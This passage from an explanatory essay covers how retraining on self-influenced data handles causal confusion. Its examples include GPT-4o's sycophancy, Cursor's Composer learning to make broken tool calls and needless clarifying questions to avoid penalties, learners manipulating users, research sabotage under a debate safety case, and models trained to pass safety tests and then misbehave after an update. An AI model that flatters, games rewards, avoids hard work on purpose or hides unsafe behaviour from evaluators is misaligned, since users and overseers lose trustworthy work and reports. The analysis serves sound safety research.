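The process would settle if doctors responded gradually to the predictions. Suppose they treat a randomly chosen share of patients equal to twice the predicted risk r. The death rate is then 0.30 − 0.30r. Successive models predict 30, 21, 23.7 and 22.9 percent, and retraining converges to 23.1 percent, which is also the share of patients who die. Each patient's actual risk is 30 percent without treatment and 15 percent with it. The 23.1 percent is an average of the two that depends on how readily these doctors treat, so more cautious doctors would produce a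 different stable model from the same patients. Stability therefore shows only that the model's predictions match the data it helps produce, and a causally wrong model can meet that condition indefinitely.

A model can even lower its loss by giving a feature too much weight. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, because the prediction itself influences the outcome. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest loss on the data it induces, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, the feature alone shifts the probability by 0.1, but the stable model has θ = 0.143 and the optimal one has θ = 0.25. The optimal θ is larger because stronger predictions make the outcomes less random and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues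 prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small and the loss is well behaved, but the optimal model minimizes prediction error, while the hospital cares about reducing deaths.

A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions to several models retrained at once and to models trained partly on their predecessors' output. These results also require limits on how strongly the models affect the data.

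### Feedback stronger than the signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about cases where the model's influence is large. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts:

E[Y | X] = α f\*(X) + β h(X)

Here h is the deployed model's prediction and f\* is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, Y might be watch time and f\* the quality of a video, while β reflects the extra views that a video gets because the site promotes whatever it expects people to watch. Developers retrain with squared error plus a penalty δ on large predictions, which gives

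fₜ₊₁ = (α f\* + β fₜ) / (1 + δ)

If the magnitude of β is less than 1 + δ, the predictions converge to a multiple of f\*. A stronger influence therefore needs a larger penalty. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, the first model's errors shrink by 10 percent each round, and about 90 percent of the error is gone after 22 rounds. The model eventually ranks the videos correctly, but its absolute predictions still depend on the feedback.

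This is a good argument that retraining can remove correlations the model created, but it doesn't show that retraining will remove correlations that were there before, because f\* includes everything the inputs predict without the model's influence. If professional studios make better videos and also use brighter thumbnails, brightness is part of the stable signal, and retraining will converge to a model that uses it.

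The ranking can also be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others. For example, if one video has a signal of 1.0 and feedback of 0.5, and another has a signal of 0.8 and feedback of 0.7, then without a penalty their predictions converge to 2.0 and 2.67, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt notes that with uneven feedback the stable predictions need not be proportional to f\*.

His most useful result for causal questions is a way to separate the two parts by comparing successive models. With the gradual doctors, the models predicted 30, 21 and 23.7 percent. The second change (+2.7 points) is −0.3 times the first (−9 points), so the feedback strength is −0.3. The stable part is then 21 + 0.3 × 30 = 30 percent, which is the risk without treatment. Three rounds of ordinary retraining are therefore enough to recover this risk, even though no later model would predict it. But this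 works only if people respond in proportion to the prediction and nothing else changes between rounds.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each new training set is human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the first model's influence halves about every seven rounds. If developers also keep all the older generated text, halving the first model's influence takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. In both cases the model converges to the distribution of the human text, including any spurious correlations in it.

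### What the records have to contain

The hospital could more simply record who received treatment and give the model that column. A model trained on the original records and those from round 1 learns a risk of 30 percent for untreated patients and 15 percent for treated ones. Doctors can compare the untreated risk with their threshold. That risk stays at 30 percent however many patients they treat, so the cycle stops. But the training data must include both treated and untreated patients. If the hospital discards the original records and treats everyone with the symptom, the column is the same for all of them and the model can't learn what treatment does.

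The column can also mislead if doctors respond to something the records omit. Suppose half the patients have severe illness, with a 45 percent risk of death, and half have mild illness, with a 15 percent risk. Doctors recognise the severe cases at the bedside and treat only those patients, which lowers their risk to 22.5 percent. The records then show that 22.5 percent of treated patients die, compared with 15 percent of untreated ones, so the treatment appears to increase the risk of death.

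Assigning some treatments at random would fix this, but if the hospital randomised 100 patients and left 50 of them untreated, it should expect seven or eight extra deaths. It could justify randomising only while doctors had real doubt about whether the treatment works, or while there was too little of it for everyone. Even then, 100 patients would be too few, because the estimated difference in death rates of 15 percentage points would have a standard error of about 8 points.

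Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked how much developers can learn if they log the model's predictions. They want to estimate

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for a person with features x if the model were to predict ŷ. Their method trains a second model that takes both the features and the logged prediction as inputs. They prove that this can't work in general if the deployed model always gives the same prediction for the same features. The data then contain only one prediction for each x, and nothing separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features.

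They identify three situations in which it can work:

- **Random predictions.** If the deployed model adds noise to its output, similar people receive different predictions and the developers can compare them.
- **A complicated deployed model.** Suppose the outcome depends on x in a straight line, while the deployed model's prediction also depends on x². Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the prediction.
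- **Predictions in categories.** Patients just above and just below a threshold are almost alike but receive different labels, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold shows the effect of the label.

The last two also require assumptions about how the effects combine. The simplest assumption is that the prediction adds the same amount to everyone's outcome. Without such assumptions, a threshold reveals the effect only for people close to it. Randomness in the doctors' decision could replace randomness in the prediction if the hospital records the decision, but standard ERM alone cannot use that randomness.

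Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on census data with simulated feedback and 200,000 training examples. When the deployed model was linear and deterministic, adding its predictions as an input made the second model worse. The second model attributed the whole outcome to the logged prediction, much as de Haan and colleagues' policies relied on their own last action, and it failed when the researchers changed the deployed model. Adding even a little noise, making the deployed model more complicated, or rounding its predictions each solved the problem. The second model then did as well under the new deployed model as one trained on data from that new model.

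The simulation was designed to satisfy the method's other assumptions, that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. A model that predicts the spread of an infection would violate the second assumption, because treating one patient protects others.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

People also shape training data by judging a model's output. In preference-based reward learning, a rater sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A reward model learns to score the preferred attempts higher, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn high scores. Spurious correlations can therefore also enter training through the reward, which may rely on them.

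In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward, so they could check the learned reward against it. The table gives percentages.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
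|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

The learned reward also scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the fault was in the reward, not the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which is negative behind it, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Training had pushed the policy into situations where the correlation no longer held.

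In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues tested whether new comparisons of the spinning robot would correct the reward model. They sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old attempts, added the comparisons to the data, and trained the reward model and the policy a little further. After 50 repetitions, the reward model still had a very low test error and the policy still performed poorly. The experiment doesn't show why, but brief fine-tuning may have left the old shortcut in place, as it did in Lubana's networks. Whatever the cause, the result is direct evidence against assuming that feedback on a model's own behaviour will be enough to correct it.

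Developers train language models on comparisons too, either directly with DPO or through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model first. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues (2026) assumed that a model values an answer by adding up weighted features, such as helpfulness and length, and proved that both methods leave some weight on spurious features even with unlimited data. According to a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), this happens both because preferred answers contain more of the spurious feature on average and because the feature is correlated with the ones that matter.

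Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers, and to label one of each pair the winner at random. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

½ [log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + log(1 + eᵐ)]

which is lowest when m is 0. Two equally helpful answers of different lengths get equal scores only if length has no weight, so every such tie pushes that weight towards zero. The developers don't need to know that length is the problem, as long as some of the ties happen to differ in it.

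Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with about a billion parameters, which had to choose between two hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined the right answer, but irrelevant details, such as street number and lobby size, were almost perfectly correlated with it in training. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent when the researchers kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

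| Ties added to the training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| 30 percent, with similar irrelevant details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| 30 percent, with very different irrelevant details | 92 | 83 | 87 |

Extra data alone can't explain the gain, because both sets of ties were the same size and one helped more. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25 percent as the number of ordinary comparisons rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 percent by 32,000 comparisons.

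These results come from small models and artificial data. With real raters, ties would be hard to find, because a rater who is impressed by long answers will seldom call a long answer and a short one equally good. *Selective Tie Learning* addresses a different problem, the resources needed to train on many ties, by selecting the ties that most influence how much the model relies on spurious features.

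### Training on live users

Users' reactions are cheaper to collect than raters' judgements and come from real use, but what users like is only correlated with what helps them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

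The usual checks did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model in a small A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. An A/B test that measures approval can't detect that a model has learned to seek approval, because seeking approval raises the score.

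OpenAI dealt with the sycophancy by changing the model's standing instructions and then restoring the previous version, starting three days after the rollout finished, rather than by training the model further. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published earlier the same week, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Its diagnosis is an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

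Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on live use much more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on the suggestions that users accept and reject. Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor can collect users' responses to the current version, convert them into rewards, update the weights, and test and release the result in about five hours. This short cycle keeps the data almost fully on-policy.

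In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are modest, and the first measure could also rise if a model attempted only safe edits. Cursor found two shortcuts, one of which worked in much this way:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid, so a broken call on a hard task avoided any penalty. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model fails 70 percent of the time. Trying earns −0.4 on average and a broken call earns 0. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.
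- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and code that Composer didn't write couldn't lower it. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both shortcuts came from a mistake in the reward, which counted the absence of a bad outcome as good work, and not from causal confusion in the policy. The policy had learned correctly that a broken call prevents a penalty. More training on the same reward would have strengthened both habits. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least exposes such problems, because users trying to get something done will complain, whereas a simulated benchmark would record a higher score. That is plausible for broken code, which users notice quickly, but less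 convincing for flattery, which users rated highly.

### Making users easier to predict

A recommender that learns to predict clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a shift that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner doesn't respond to it, for example because training rewards each prediction separately and ignores its later effects. They are concerned that an apparently harmless change in the training method can make the learner start responding to the incentive.

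They tested this with a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent trained only on immediate reward should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future conditions, which in this test stands for manipulating users. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents trained this way often cooperated, particularly in large populations,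 even though the reward was the same.

One reason is that selection over several steps favours copies that have improved their own situation. The other is a form of causal confusion. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous step, so cooperation is correlated with the good rewards in the bottom row. If the current choice matches the previous one 90 percent of the time, the average reward is −0.1 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting, even though defecting would give a higher immediate reward whatever the previous choice was. Krueger and colleagues saw the effect without any population, in a simple algorithm (Q-learning) that estimates the immediate reward of each action from experience. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

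They also simulated a news recommender. By design, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it produced larger shifts only when accuracy was above about 60 percent, which suggests that only fairly capable learners benefit from changing their users. Correcting a recommender's causal errors wouldn't remove the incentive to change users, since a model that correctly predicts how its articles affect people can steer them better.

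Krueger and colleagues' countermeasure, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any change it makes. This reduced cooperation in the game almost to the ordinary level, except in some small populations, where it remained as high as 20 percent. Context swapping didn't work well in the news simulation.

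## The cost of errors made before training corrects them

Online training corrects causal confusion by exposing the model's mistakes, so the model has to make them first. Kirk left open whether such training is enough. The answer therefore depends on how much harm the mistakes do, as well as on whether they eventually stop.

### The low-stakes condition

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described when the harm from errors made before retraining stays acceptable. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. In such a situation, a system may behave badly for a while after a distribution shift, but retraining adapts it before the damage adds up, so developers don't have to solve distribution shift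 beforehand. Christiano proposed the condition to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good training objective.

In his formal version, Uₜ(y) is the expected utility if somebody sets the system's output at step t to y and the system does what its developers want from then on. The largest difference that one output can make to Uₜ is ρ, and the latency k is the number of steps before training on a decision can affect the model. Over T decisions, the goal is a total utility within

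O(ρk√T)

of an aligned system's, where O allows for a constant factor. If T grows a hundredfold, the permitted loss grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Uₜ is an interventional quantity, and Christiano assumes that the system sometimes acts at random so that its data can reveal it.

His argument also assumes an objective that measures Uₜ correctly, though he accepts that nobody can compute it exactly. One reader added that the training signal then has to do all the generalising that the model no longer needs to do. Tien's robots illustrate the danger of a faulty objective, since 50 rounds of new comparisons did not repair their learned reward.

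Another premise is that gradient descent finds a good model. The √T bound holds for convex losses, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano expects similar behaviour anyway, because weak optimisation should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike. That argument is less convincing for shortcuts, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof describes a network that learns the shortcut easily while the true rule stays suppressed. In that network, weak optimisation hurts the sound model more. Christiano does say that a satisfactory method needs an explanation of why the aligned model isn't much harder to find.

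Christiano acknowledges that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. Continual training corrects this decline only if the training objective measures it.

### What two percent costs

Suppose a shift comes every 10,000 decisions and online training takes 200 decisions to correct the resulting confusion. The model makes 2 percent of its decisions while confused. If 30 percent of those are wrong and all its other decisions are right, it makes 60 errors per shift and is right 99.4 percent of the time. A shop that loses $5 on each bad recommendation loses $300 per shift, or 3 cents per recommendation, a loss it may well accept.

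If one error in 1,000 causes an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 6 percent per shift and 45 percent over ten shifts. Accuracy is still 99.4 percent, so we can't use it to tell this system from the shop's.

The delay before training corrects an error is better measured in decisions than in hours. A system with the traffic of Cursor's Tab model, which handles 400 million requests a day, would answer more than 80 million requests during a five-hour update cycle.

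The 2 percent also doesn't shrink over time if each correction only teaches the model another shortcut. In its simplest form, the √T bound compares the learner with one fixed model. If a fixed model that relies on the true cause would do well after every shift, a learner that meets the bound can't keep making 60 errors at each shift, though a model retrained from one shortcut to the next can. A shop may tolerate those errors indefinitely, so low stakes make causal confusion less important to remove but don't help remove it.

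### Average error rates and clusters

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the low-stakes condition to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

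The agent learns through debate, in which AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a judge's decision determines the reward. The same training continues in deployment, where every action is evaluated through debate and the model is updated every k steps. Buhl and colleagues argue that this keeps the error rate below some limit ε. If sabotaging the research takes at least Z bad actions, and Z is well above the number of errors expected in one run, the agent is unlikely to succeed.

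Causal confusion complicates this calculation because its errors cluster. If the 10,000 decisions in the earlier example are divided into runs of 1,000, the 60 errors average six per run. If they fell at random, fewer than one run in 100,000 would contain 20. But all 60 come within 200 decisions of the shift, so they will usually fall in a single run. If Z is 20, that run could cause the harm even though the long-run average looks safe. The developer therefore has to limit errors within each run by updating often enough to catch a confusion early. Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence that updates are frequent enough.

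They don't think current techniques support a strong version of their argument, and they say it fails in high-stakes settings. One of their ideas for those settings is to evaluate and train on candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, which would reveal some mistakes before they cause harm.

### Errors that no later training can undo

Most formal guarantees for online learning rely on trying everything, which works only if the learner can recover from every error. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show the problem with an agent that has two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

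Some definitions of regret miss this failure because they evaluate the agent only on the situations it reaches. After the wrong choice, every action is equally bad, so the agent counts as doing as well as possible. Christiano's Uₜ avoids this mistake by counting a decision's later consequences as part of its value. With this definition, the loss ρ is enormous, and the low-stakes condition fails.

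Plaut and colleagues propose giving the agent a mentor it can ask what to do before it acts. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), they proved that in general an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The 2025 paper adds further assumptions, mainly that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

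The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on total regret over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret per step takes about four million times as many steps.

The agent also needs a sound way to judge how similar two situations are. If the braking car compared situations mainly by the dashboard light, it would treat a road with a pedestrian ahead and the light off as an ordinary open road, and it would not ask for help. A mentor protects against causal confusion only if the confusion doesn't also affect the agent's decision to ask for help.

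### When a trained model starts to act

Krueger and Kirk worried about the sudden shift that occurs when a model trained on fixed data begins to act. Because of this shift, the period of harmful errors before training corrects them comes at the very start of deployment.

In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) trained agents on recordings of simulated control tasks, then continued with reinforcement learning in the same environment. Every algorithm that started from a near-optimal policy got much worse in at least one of two tasks. In another comparison, agents using a standard algorithm called SAC fell to nearly random performance in two of three tasks before they recovered.

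Wang and colleagues trace much of this to situations missing from the recordings, where the agent's estimate of future reward is arbitrary and may be far too high. When the agent explores such a situation, an inflated estimate makes the action that led there look more valuable, so the agent keeps returning until experience corrects the estimate. This need not involve a spurious feature, but it means that an agent's performance can drop during training before it improves.

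Cautious algorithms largely avoided the fall but learned slowly. Wang and colleagues' method keeps the old policy alongside a new one and lets the new one act more as its measured performance improves. Their example is a hospital's heating system, which can't leave patients uncomfortable while it learns. According to *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024), no method that discards the recordings can avoid an initial fall in every case.

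Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) found in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that a design that works in one setting can fail completely in another. They recommend preserving the old policy or the old data, whichever is better, while leaving room to learn. Keeping a causally confused policy limits the initial damage but also makes the shortcut harder to unlearn.

### Feedback that comes late or never

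The figure of 200 decisions assumes that the outcome of each decision is known soon after it is made. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and learns after two years whether a borrower has repaid. It makes 24,000 loans before the first outcome arrives. If a shift comes every 10,000 loans, two more shifts have occurred by then, so each correction addresses conditions that no longer hold. The model then makes nearly all of its decisions while causally confused, up from 2 percent.

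Some errors never produce the feedback needed to correct them. If the bank's model wrongly treats a postcode as a cause of default and rejects everyone who lives there, the bank never sees whether those people would have repaid. Approving a few of them at random would reveal the mistake, though some would default. Christiano acknowledges that the best decision can depend on facts that take years to emerge, and he lowers the goal to doing as well as an aligned model in expectation. That is a reasonable standard for judging a decision, but the bank would still lack the repayment data it needs to correct its model.

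### A problem of capability or of alignment

A comment on the 2022 essay, *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, disputed how much this matters for the gravest risks from AI. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution" and "x-risk" for "existential risk".) The commenter thought causal confusion was "much more about capabilities than about alignment", meaning that it limits what a system can do more than it gives the system unwanted aims. The commenter also thought such errors were inevitable, because no agent can foresee every effect of its actions in an increasingly complex world. People did not foresee every effect of putting lead in petrol, for example. A superintelligence might be confused about something as important as human consciousness, but the commenter thought other dangers were much greater.

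Kirk replied that the essay was mainly about scaling, and that causally confused models probably wouldn't count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought would almost by definition not be confused. He thus conceded much of the commenter's point about superintelligence.

But the essay also describes a model that is confused about what its goal consists of, which is one route to goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a support assistant is rewarded for solving customers' problems, and every solved case in training ended with a closed ticket. The assistant may learn to pursue closed tickets. This is a problem with its goal rather than its capability, because it can understand exactly what makes a ticket close, and greater skill only helps it close more tickets without solving customers' problems.

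Training also corrects one kind of error more easily than the other. A car's failure to brake is obvious, whereas any log that counts closed tickets records the assistant's failures as successes. Online training will penalise the assistant's errors too if the company keeps rewarding solved problems and can tell when a problem is solved. The essay also argues against relying on ordinary progress in AI to correct these errors, because many powerful capabilities may not require proper causal understanding.

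### Evaluating a model that keeps changing

Every correction also changes the tested model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning in deployment, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and external approvals all apply to particular weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a coding assistant's behavior might drift. When the assistant refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant trains on user satisfaction, it may learn to treat objections as a sign of legitimacy and refuse less often. This would be a new causal confusion, since objecting doesn't make a request safe. The results of the original refusal test would also no longer apply to the assistant.

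More thorough testing before an update can't solve this. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee its behaviour after even one training step. For example, a model with two weights and the output w₂w₁x behaves identically whether its weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. But after one training step on the input 1 with the target 2, using a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the first version's output for that input rises from 1 to 1.21, while the second's rises to 11.01.

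Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved after one harmless update. They trained the models to do this, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it does. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggests the amount of added training as one measure of how much a model has changed, and this result still counts against using that measure.

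Official bodies have begun to address changing models. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* reports that the EU AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor their performance throughout their lifetime, and that the US standards agency NIST described monitoring after deployment as "vast and fragmented" in 2026. For medical devices, *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites 2023 principles from American, Canadian and British regulators on predetermined change control plans. In these plans, a manufacturer specifies in advance what it will change and how it will test the result.

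*RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set from shifted conditions. It measures drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing:

D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. A high D identifies requests to inspect, though some changes may be improvements. A low D can be misleading. If the driving software learns to rely on the green symbol in new cars but still uses the brake light in old ones, its decisions on old recordings may not change at all. Small changes can also accumulate, since 50 updates with a D of 1 percent could together alter as many as half of all outcomes. Developers should therefore also compare each version with the one that passed the full evaluation. *Thomson* (2026) similarly calls for evaluations that show what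 has changed since the starting checkpoint.

To detect causal confusion, the test sets also need pairs of inputs for the counterfactual test. Developers have to add pairs whenever a new shortcut becomes plausible, and keep all of them out of the training data so the model can't learn the test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete system to be deployed, including its memory and tools, independently of the scores used to select the update.

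The Oxford group also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update, which could reveal damage before behaviour changes. The group acknowledges that mature methods for tracking these mechanisms through training don't yet exist. A mechanism's survival also doesn't show that the output depends on it, as with the attention head in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's X-ray study.
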